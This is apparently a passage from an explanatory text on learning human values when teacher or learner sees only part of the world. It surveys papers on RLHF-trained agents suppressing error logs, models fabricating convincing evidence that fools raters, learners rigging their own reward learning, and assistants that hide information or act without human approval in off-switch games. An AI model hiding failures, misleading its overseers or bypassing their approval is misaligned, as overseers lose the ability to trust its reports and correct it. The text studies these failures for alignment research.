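An agent may even accept a loss under every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother subtracts an extra point whichever career is right. The agent still asks her, because earning 9 points as a banker is better than earning 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such behaviour if the designer relabels its reward functions suitably.

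A learner can have a reason to manipulate its learning process even when the process cannot be rigged. Take a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal so that its own side must lose. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is not riggable. But the program has a reason to reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Making the learning process uninfluenceable removes this incentive.

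Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. They compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

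The main drawback is how much the designer has to settle in advance. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But designers have good reason to want to modify it, because their first model of the teacher is likely to be wrong. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The default policy they choose determines whose answers count. In the grid, the default was to go and ask the mother, so the father's answers matter only as evidence of what she would have said.

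## What goes wrong when the teacher cannot see everything?

The first three steps assume that the teacher sees everything the learner does. Step four removes that assumption, so a teaching signal depends on what the teacher thinks happened. Cederborg and Oudeyer represent this with a *teacher world model*, w, the teacher's best guess about the state of the world and the learner's action.

The teacher now forms the guess w from what they can see, and the teacher model Ω turns w, instead of the true state, into a signal. The learner therefore needs a *human belief model*, a rule that estimates w from the true state and anything the learner can sense about the teacher, such as a camera image that shows which way they are facing. The learner can chain this rule to Ω and use the result wherever Ω appeared in the earlier calculations. If the learner also knows how likely each possible belief model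 is, the problem remains well defined.

### Dust the teacher never sees

Suppose the robot sweeps the dust under the rug while the teacher is out. The teacher comes home to a clean floor, believes the dust is in the bin, and presses plus. As before, the teacher either wants the dust gone (C) or wants the flat to look clean (L), and each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5.

A learner that assumes the teacher saw everything treats this like a plus for a sweep in full view, and raises L to 0.82. A learner that models the teacher's view uses the chances for what the teacher believes the robot did. Both kinds of teacher press plus with probability 0.9 when they think the dust has been properly removed:

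P(L | plus) = 0.9 · 0.5 / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.5

The press carries no information about C and L, but only the second learner treats it as uninformative. The first learner's error grows with more data, and after a second hidden sweep and a second plus, it adopts sweeping as its policy. A teacher who wants the dust gone gives two mistaken pluses only 4 per cent of the time when watching, but 81 per cent of the time when the teacher is out.

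The robot often will not know whether the teacher saw it. If the probability that the teacher saw it is q, a teacher who wants the dust gone presses plus with probability 0.2 · q + 0.9 · (1 − q). For q = 0.5 this is 0.55, and a plus raises L to 0.62.

Step four also changes the utility function. Cederborg and Oudeyer let u* depend on the teacher's world model as well as on the world, because people can care about both. One teacher wants the dust gone, and another wants to believe that it is gone. (The second differs from a teacher with wish L, who knows about the dust under the rug and doesn't mind.) If teachers react to what they think happened, button presses cannot distinguish these two. Both disapprove when they see the dust go under the rug, and both approve when they think it is in the bin. Their wishes differ only in cases where the teacher is mistaken, and teachers can't knowingly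 react to a mistake they are still making. To tell them apart, the robot would have to describe such a case and ask, for instance, whether the teacher would want to hear about a failure they would otherwise never discover.

### Acting where the teacher can see

Cederborg and Oudeyer's remedy is to sweep while the teacher is watching. They compare this to a map-building robot turning on the light because its camera is unreliable in dark rooms.

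The robot can expect to gain 0.40 bits of information about C and L from a sweep in full view of the teacher, and none from a hidden sweep. If there is an even chance that the teacher is watching, the expected gain is only 0.12 bits, because the robot can no longer be sure what a plus refers to. Making sure the teacher is watching is therefore worth some delay.

The remedy has limits. A camera can show that the teacher is facing the rug, but not that they noticed what went under it. The teacher also never sees some consequences. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention a teacher who is delighted with a clean flat but would object if they knew that the noise had disturbed the neighbours. The robot could clean in front of this teacher every day without learning of the objection, unless it told them about the neighbours. Much of the value of a cleaning robot is that it works while its owner is elsewhere.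 It can arrange a few demonstrations for the teacher to watch, but it has to apply what it learns to situations they will not see.

### When training rewards appearances

Many chatbots are trained partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In a simple version, people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to score well by that function. The standard method assumes that these people have seen everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when they have not.

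Their learner sees the whole world, but their teacher sees only a record o of each trajectory τ, such as a log file. Every trajectory has a true total reward G(τ). On seeing o, the teacher gives each trajectory a probability B(τ | o). These probabilities make up the *belief matrix* B, which has a row for every possible record and a column for every trajectory. The teacher judges a record by the total reward they expect to lie behind it:

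(B·G)(o) = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. When comparing two records, the teacher is Boltzmann-rational about these expectations, not about the true totals. Their beliefs need not be accurate, or even follow from Bayes' rule.

Suppose that each trajectory always produces the same record, O(τ). With unlimited comparisons, a learner that ignores the teacher's limited view will infer the following function, up to a constant:

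G_obs(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ))

G_obs measures how good a trajectory looks to the teacher. Training selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, when it should select the policy with the highest average true reward, J.

The teacher overestimates a trajectory when G_obs exceeds G and underestimates it when G exceeds G_obs. Lang and colleagues average the size of each error over everything a policy does, counting a trajectory as zero if it has no error of that kind. They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

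- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher J_obs and a higher average overestimate. It looks better, and the teacher's opinion of it is further above the truth.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimate but also a lower J. It corrects an opinion that was too low, at a cost in true reward.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the learner to intend anything.

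Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to fail in this setting. Take a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and compare it with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem follows from an equation that holds for every policy:

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the policy must have a higher overestimate or a lower underestimate. A higher overestimate with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate with a lower J is overjustification.

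### A log file with nothing in it

One of Lang and colleagues' examples can produce either failure, depending on the numbers. A software agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then try to install a package called CUDA, which is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the teacher dislikes the hiding.

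The teacher sees only the log. If the log records the driver but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Stopping has a total of 1 and a hidden failure has a total of −5, so a teacher who thinks the two are equally likely values this log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, and the teacher values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore raises the teacher's estimate by 2 even though it lowers the true total by 1.

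The table gives the average values of the three serious options in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the teacher suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and that probability is 0.9.

| Policy after installing the driver | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
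|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the teacher overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average but judges the best policy correctly. The second case is an example of overjustification. The agent should stop, but a suspicious teacher would take the silent log for a hidden failure. RLHF instead selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because a visible failure at least proves that the agent has hidden nothing.

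Making the teacher more suspicious helps only in some cases. In the first case, RLHF selects the honest installation once the suspicion exceeds 5/6. But if the chance of success is below one third, stopping is the best policy, and no level of suspicion leads RLHF to select it. Enough suspicion keeps the agent from hiding failures, but it still attempts installations that are not worth attempting. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated teacher's choices, with an even chance of success, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

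The opposite arrangement, in which the log shows only failures, causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation of a package called NumPy leaves no message, so a teacher who trusts the agent will assume that no message means success. The agent can then earn approval by skipping the installation.

### What a correct belief model leaves open

These failures come from a learner that wrongly assumes the teacher saw everything. Lang and colleagues also consider a learner that knows the teacher's belief matrix exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can infer G up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*:

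ker B ∩ im Γ

The operation Γ sums the rewards of single states into a total for each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, contains every set of totals that some reward function could produce. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every set of totals that averages to zero under the teacher's beliefs, whatever record the teacher sees. If a set of totals belongs to both, adding it to G changes none of the teacher's choices, so the learner cannot detect it.

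The CUDA example shows how harmful this can be. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a teacher who sees that log thinks the two cases equally likely. Adding 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed, and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with errors logged, would then change neither the teacher's expected reward nor any comparison they make. An agent that adopted the altered reward would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the teacher's beliefs. Unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity from step one, this ambiguity affects which policy is best.

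In the NumPy example, no ambiguity remains. The teacher cannot distinguish a silent success from no attempt, but each reward belongs to a single state, and many of the same states occur in trajectories with other logs. The learner can use those trajectories to work out the value of stopping, then subtract its contribution from the teacher's judgement of the silent log to find the value of success.

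Lang and colleagues tested both learners on a simulated teacher in four versions of these examples. The standard learner never found the best policy. The learner that used the belief matrix found it in three versions, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, since the theory predicted a remaining ambiguity. In the fourth version, the case above in which the agent hides errors, the agent kept hiding them.

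Nobody will know a real teacher's belief matrix exactly, so it matters how much a small error would distort the result. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the matrix causes only a small error in the inferred totals. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result for the discount factor, where even a tiny error removes the guarantee. But the bound from Lang and colleagues also depends on how clearly the teacher's beliefs separate one reward function from another. If two very different reward functions lead to almost the same choices, the permitted error may be too small to be useful in practice.

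The matrix is a bigger obstacle, because it needs an entry for every pair of a record and a trajectory, and different people would need different matrices. Lang and colleagues point out that people do not form beliefs about whole states of a complex world, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them. Cederborg and Oudeyer's version of step four is less demanding in one respect, because their teacher has a single best guess rather than a probability for every possibility. In their version, the learner also estimates the belief model by observing the teacher, which Lang and colleagues' theorems do not address.

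A designer could rely less on a belief model by combining many judgements based on partial records with a few based on full inspections, which take more effort. The teacher could also question the learner about what happened, although the learner would then have to translate its own concepts into the teacher's. All of this assumes that the learner can alter the record only by changing the world, which is no longer true once the learner reports on its own work.

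### Raters with three minutes

A teacher can also overlook things that are visible to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They compared the outputs of two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Raters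 earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each task used 250 questions.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward function fitted to human judgements of this task and once with one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The rule matched raters' judgements almost as well as the raters matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

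| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. Raters checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before, so they had not become lazier. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of raters made more errors on the trained model, too many for a few gullible people to account for the result.

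The raters' comments helped to explain why. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Raters found it hard to follow and fell back on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this is deceptive inflation, except that the raters were limited by time rather than by what they could see. The robot that waits for its teacher to watch would not avoid this problem either, because a teacher can watch the work without checking it.

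Later work has cast serious doubt on the training half of the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the findings. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had run a check in which they rewarded correct answers directly. The model became more accurate and misled people much less, which they took as some evidence that their training code worked.

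The critics tested only one setting, and in the forum version of *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* they call their empirical evidence "not comprehensive". They also distinguish feedback from paid annotators, which standard training uses, from feedback given by ordinary users. They dispute how the models came to produce misleading outputs, not the finding that raters accepted them. The original study therefore still shows that competent people with a few minutes to check the work in front of them can miss errors in it. But its percentages should not be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF worsens this problem. The criticism does not affect Lang and colleagues' theorem, which describes the policy training would select with unlimited data, not how often real training reaches it.

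### A teacher who misjudges what the learner can do

A teacher who sees everything that happens can still be wrong about what the learner is able to do, and this distorts their instructions as well as their feedback. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, study this problem in a deliberately simple setting, where the result of every action is certain and a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end.

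In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, which is not what the person had in mind. The person also gives the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The person does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

A learner that takes the plan as a demonstration to copy will get stuck on the ladder. If it discards the plan as impossible and keeps only the request, it will make bad tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the robot simulate the plan in the *teacher's* model of the robot, where climbing works, and look at the state in which the teacher expects it to end. Let G_H be the goal the teacher stated and G* the goal they really have. If the teacher's plan achieves G* in their own model, then

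G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ the facts the teacher expects to be true at the end

where ⊆ means that every fact in the first list is also in the second. The stated goal is *misaligned* if the robot has some plan that achieves G_H but not G*, as the plan with the poor leaves does.

Suppose the teacher expects four relevant facts to be true at the end: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has climbed it. Only the first was in the request, so any combination of the other three might also matter, which leaves eight possible goals. The robot does not have to find out which is correct. If it can reach the good leaves another way and can move the ladder, the only fact it cannot bring about is having climbed it, so it can ask whether that matters. If the answer is no, making good tea and leaving the ladder by the cupboard satisfies every remaining goal. Mechergui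 and Sreedharan aim to find a plan that is sure to achieve the true goal while having the robot ask as few questions as possible.

Asking "Is that all you want?" would not work. The teacher may not have mentioned the good leaves because they never considered that the robot might use any others, just as they would not think to specify that tea should contain water. Asking about a specific fact avoids this problem because the teacher no longer has to foresee what the robot might do.

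Acting in full view only partly solves this problem. A teacher who watches the robot fail to climb a ladder learns something about its abilities, but a teacher who watches it make tea with poor leaves may conclude that it ignored their instructions. The robot would do better to tell the teacher that it cannot climb.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method works only if the robot knows what the teacher believes about it. If the robot wrongly thinks the teacher knows it cannot climb, the plan makes no sense in the simulated model and gives no clue about the leaves. The teacher must also have reasoned correctly from their mistaken beliefs, so that the plan would achieve what they want if the robot were as they imagine it.

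## What goes wrong when the learner cannot see everything either?

Step five removes the learner's full view of the world. The robot now has only a camera, a dirt sensor and its own records, so it has to estimate the state of the flat as well as what the teacher believes about it. Cederborg and Oudeyer expect little to change in theory, because in step four the learner already used the world state much like a sensor reading, as evidence of what the teacher perceived.

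This is right for a learner that only interprets signals. Suppose the robot vacuums beside the rug and cannot tell where the dust went. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the dust being in the bag and 0.2 to it being under the rug. The teacher, who can see where the dust is, does not press plus. With the usual chances of a plus and equal priors, the probability that the teacher wants the dust gone (C) rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The probability that the dust is under the rug also rises, from 0.2 to 0.53, so the robot has learned about the dust's location as well as the teacher's wishes. It updates both together using Bayes' rule, as it did with wishes and teacher models in step two.

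But this treatment leaves out what happens when the robot and the teacher act on different information. Each may know things the other needs to make decisions. Anything one of them does can then inform the other, and the robot can influence what the teacher sees.

### A game with two partial views

In the assistance games of step three, the human's wishes were the only thing hidden from the robot. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a version in which neither player need see the whole world. A *partially observable assistance game* keeps the shared reward and the hidden parameters θ of the earlier game, and adds a rule for what each player sees:

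O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A)

This is the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A after their actions a_H and a_A lead to the new state s′.

Each player chooses actions based on their own past observations and actions. An *optimal policy pair* is a pair of strategies with the highest expected discounted reward. The human's observation depends partly on the assistant's action, so the assistant may be able to change what the human sees without changing anything else.

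Finding an optimal policy pair is much harder here than in the fully observable game, which reduces to a POMDP. This game generally doesn't, unless the players share all their private information. The theorems below therefore describe what the best strategies are like, but give little guidance on how a real system would find them.

### Why an ideal assistant sometimes hides things

Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, by leaving things out or adding noise, without knowing the true state.

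An assistant that shares the human's reward often has good reason to reveal its failures. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, the package from the log-file example, on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does better to skip it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human can run the experiment only after a success, which raises the average reward to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' example, which was trained on human approval, suppressed its error messages.

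More generally, if the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. But an assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have to interfere. In another example, a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant can see which are compatible with the other software, but the human cannot. Installing a compatible version is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The assistant cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. If only one of four available versions is compatible, a human with the full list picks it a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, the human always picks it. Every optimal policy pair in this game requires the assistant to hide versions, and the human can take the shortened list at face value.

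This seems to contradict the standard theorem that more information never lowers the expected reward of a single rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. There is no contradiction if the human knows the assistant's policy, because the full list then shows which versions exist and the shortened one shows which versions work. Nobody could reconstruct either list from the other, so shortening the list adds information as well as removing it.

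Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing what the human could learn if the human knew how the assistant chooses its actions. They prove that every game has an optimal policy pair without such interference. The assistant can switch to any more informative policy that has the same effects on the world, and the human can ignore the extra information and act as before. By this definition, an assistant can also interfere by doing nothing. If it knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, it withholds the evidence that a visible failed attempt would have given the human.

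They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy, or who has accurate probabilities for the possible policies, can still assign accurate probabilities to states of the world. Few users of a real assistant are likely to have that knowledge or those probabilities.

An assistant that could tell the human which versions are compatible would not need to hide any. Emmons and colleagues prove that a message channel always removes this reason for interfering if it takes no time or effort to use and can carry everything the assistant knows. They add that real messages take time to read, and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

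### Choices that are really questions

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers in a cluster for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer on the human's behalf. Both computers available now are CPU computers, so without interference the human's choice would reveal only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU computer, the choice reveals whether the human prefers GPUs or CPUs.

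Suppose, for illustration, that the right type of computer is worth 10 and the right brand is worth 1. Without the disguise, the assistant guesses the type for the later job and earns 5 on average. With it, the assistant earns 10, and the human loses at most 1 by picking the wrong brand now.

The human could convey the same information without interference by choosing the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". So an optimal policy pair without interference exists, but it relies on a code that few people would think of using. Emmons and colleagues instead consider a human who *acts naively*, meaning that they take the best immediate reward whenever their choice does not affect the state of the world. In some games, no optimal policy pair combines such a human with an assistant that never interferes. This remains true even if the assistant can send the human messages, because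 the human has the information that the assistant lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both can send each other messages.

In this example, asking the person directly would be enough. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a nuisance. Even then, the disguise has a drawback that the game does not include. A person who takes the menu at face value has a false belief about the cluster, and if they discover the trick, the assistant may misinterpret their later choices.

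### Hiding how much is at stake

A third reason for interfering is human error. A human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which reveals the better setting and how much better it is, or a short summary, which reveals only the better setting. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

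After the summary, the human compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98.2 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93. After the manual page, the human chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time if the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1 per cent of the time if it is worth 1. The average is (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary.

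The human in this example makes more mistakes after reading the manual because they sometimes learn that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues give the intuition that a long page is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. The result also depends on β. For a less reliable human with β = 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52. For every β above zero, there is some game in which a perfect assistant has to interfere, but an assistant would need an accurate model of the person's mistakes to decide what to leave out in a particular case.

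Emmons and colleagues examined the trade-off by simulating a human who chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some. Before the human chooses, the assistant can hide the products with the lowest second attributes, treating any it cannot see as 0.5. Hiding a product gives the human some information about its second attribute but prevents the human from seeing its first.

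The average values are easy to calculate exactly for two extreme kinds of human, if the assistant sees two of the second attributes:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the best visible first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | **1.35** |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | **1.21** | 1.21 |

The assistant should hide four products from a human who chooses at random, and so make the choice itself, but only one from a reliable human. Simulations of the range in between, with 30,000 trials per setting, showed the same pattern. When the assistant had no private observations, every additional hidden product lowered the reward. The more it could see, the more it benefited from hiding products.

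### Who should decide when each knows something

Partial views also affect whether an assistant should let a human stop it. In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can act at once, wait for the human's approval or switch itself off. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always do best by waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) instead give each player a private observation.

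In their first example, the assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the system, and 5 on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

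If the assistant always waits for approval, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 approves. The pair's average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and requests approval only for modern code. The human then infers from a request that the code is modern, and approves only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a rational human whose payoff it shares. If it could tell the human which kind of code it had written, it could always wait for approval, and the average would be 2.

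It would be natural to expect a better-informed human to make the assistant wait more often. A second example shows that the opposite can happen. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs for running the code:

| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait for approval. The human approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A at once and wait only with type B. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and approves otherwise, so the pair avoids the −5 payoff and averages 4/3. The human's extra knowledge is most useful if waiting always means type B, which requires the assistant not to wait with type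 A.

An assistant that had to wait every time would still average 7/6 with the better-informed human. Guaranteed deference therefore lowers the average payoff by 1/6 in this example, a loss a designer might think worth accepting. Garber and colleagues give a reason to accept it, since the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. Their model includes no penalty for waiting, so real delays would give an assistant further reasons not to ask.

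Garber and colleagues also found that an assistant can defer to the human less often when it has *less* information, or when it can send more messages but still cannot convey everything it knows. Under optimal play, more information and more messages never lower the expected payoff, so a designer cannot use the payoff to predict how often the assistant will defer. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff.

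The results change if the human infers nothing from being asked. The payoff can fall when such a human has more information, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep them less informed. The examples are small and deliberately constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Showing people something false so that they believe something true

The assistant that disguised a computer learned about the human by giving them a false belief. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) instead describes an assistant that alters a user's observations only to make their beliefs about the world more accurate. This assistant doesn't know what the user is trying to do, so it cannot steer them towards an action.

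The assistant first works out its own probabilities b for the possible states. It then predicts what the user would believe after each observation õ it could show them, and picks the one that minimises

D(õ) = Σ b(s) · log( b(s) / b_H(s | õ) )

where the sum runs over states and b_H is the assistant's model of the user's beliefs. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The model b_H is a human belief model of the kind the learner needed in step four. If the assistant doesn't know how the user misperceives things, it estimates this from their mistakes. After each practice task it finds out what the user was trying to do, then looks for beliefs that would have made their actions sensible. Knowing the goal lets it attribute the mistakes to perception, though it also has to assume that the user acts well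 on what they believe.

Twelve people tried the method on four tasks:

Users saw a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time and tried to identify it as early as possible. They were right 74.2 per cent of the time when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7 per cent when the rows came in random order, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Showing the rows from top to bottom worked much worse than either.

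In a racing game, the picture repeatedly froze for five steps. People steered as if the old picture were current, even though they could tell it was delayed. When the assistant instead showed them a predicted picture of the present, they stayed on the road much more (p < 0.001).

Users tried to reach a goal on a grid while an assistant told them about nearby objects, some of which the researchers had left off the users' map. The assistant learned from the users' behaviour that mentioning the missing objects was useless, and instead described objects that were unique and on the map. Users reached the goal faster with this help than without it (p < 0.01).

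Players of a lunar landing game tend to let the craft tilt too far. An assistant could change only the line that showed the tilt. It learned to exaggerate the angle by a different amount for each player, and the players kept the craft more level (p < 0.05).

The tilt indicator is the most interesting case because the players fly better with a less accurate display. Reddy and colleagues could not measure what the players believed, so they cannot be sure that better beliefs caused the improvement. A simulation supports their explanation. In it, a user who could take in only one object at a time had to find a place in a house. With the assistant's help, the user's success rate rose from 73 to 100 per cent, and the typical (geometric mean) probability the user gave to their true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49. But the assistant in this simulation knew exactly how the user formed beliefs.

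The method can do harm if the assistant estimates the state less accurately than the user does, or if the assistant exaggerates on the assumption that the user will believe what they are shown, and the user starts to correct for the exaggeration. Reddy and colleagues report that users' adaptation tended to help in practice.

### Rewards that the learner never perceives

A teacher may care about things that the learner cannot observe, even afterwards. Someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa usually never sees the result. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies when a learner can still learn to act well in such cases.

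The problem is in general unlearnable if we model it in the obvious way, as a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state. This is true even if there are no *traps*, which are mistakes the learner can't reverse. Consider a world with two states that look exactly the same, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. Under one hypothesis the learner should always take the first of two actions, and under the other it should always take the second. It can switch actions at any time, but since every observation is the same, experience never favours either hypothesis. If both are equally likely, every policy earns half a point per step on average, while an agent that knew the right hypothesis would earn a full point.

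The learner could treat its expected reward as the real one. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but hides the loss from not knowing which hypothesis is right. Both actions would count as worth 0.5, and so would the actions of an agent that knew the right hypothesis.

Kosoy restores learning by restricting what the reward can depend on. Two states count as the same *instrumental state* if they give the same probabilities for all later observations, whatever the learner does. The reward must be a continuous function of the instrumental state, and the reward of a random mixture of states must equal the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function there is an experiment that eventually ends and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, any experiment that eventually ends and has bounded results defines such a reward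 function.

An experiment that helps the learner understand its situation may also damage its work. In one example, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to check its work, but doing so ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and keep the shutter closed most of the time. Asking a teacher a question could play the same role as opening the shutter, since a learner cannot ask questions all the time.

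Restricting the reward is not enough for the learning guarantee that Kosoy proves, which limits the total reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The guarantee also requires the following:

- The learner sees which state it is in, though not what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier.
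- The true environment comes from a known prior.
- The experiments have a limited average length.
- The environment contains no traps.

The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, then pauses to run the reward experiment before it picks again. Kosoy left for later work the case that step five describes, in which the state is hidden too.

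The restriction on rewards also rules out some things people clearly value. For example, a bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet and be destroyed to save someone's life. It would receive no observations afterwards, so a world where the person survived and one where they died would count as the same instrumental state and have the same reward. Kosoy suggested that an outside adviser could guide the learner in such cases, but had not yet proved that this would work. The robot would have to rely on the adviser's judgement of what happens after its destruction, because it could not test this itself.

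## How can values held in one set of concepts be applied in another?

In step four the teacher could be wrong about where the dust was, but the teacher and the robot could both name the places, "under the rug" and "in the bin". Suppose instead that the robot has a sensor that counts airborne particles by size, while the teacher distinguishes only clean air from dusty air. After vacuuming, the air looks clear but is full of fine particles. Even if the robot shows the teacher every reading, so that nothing is hidden, the teacher will still have no opinion about the readings.

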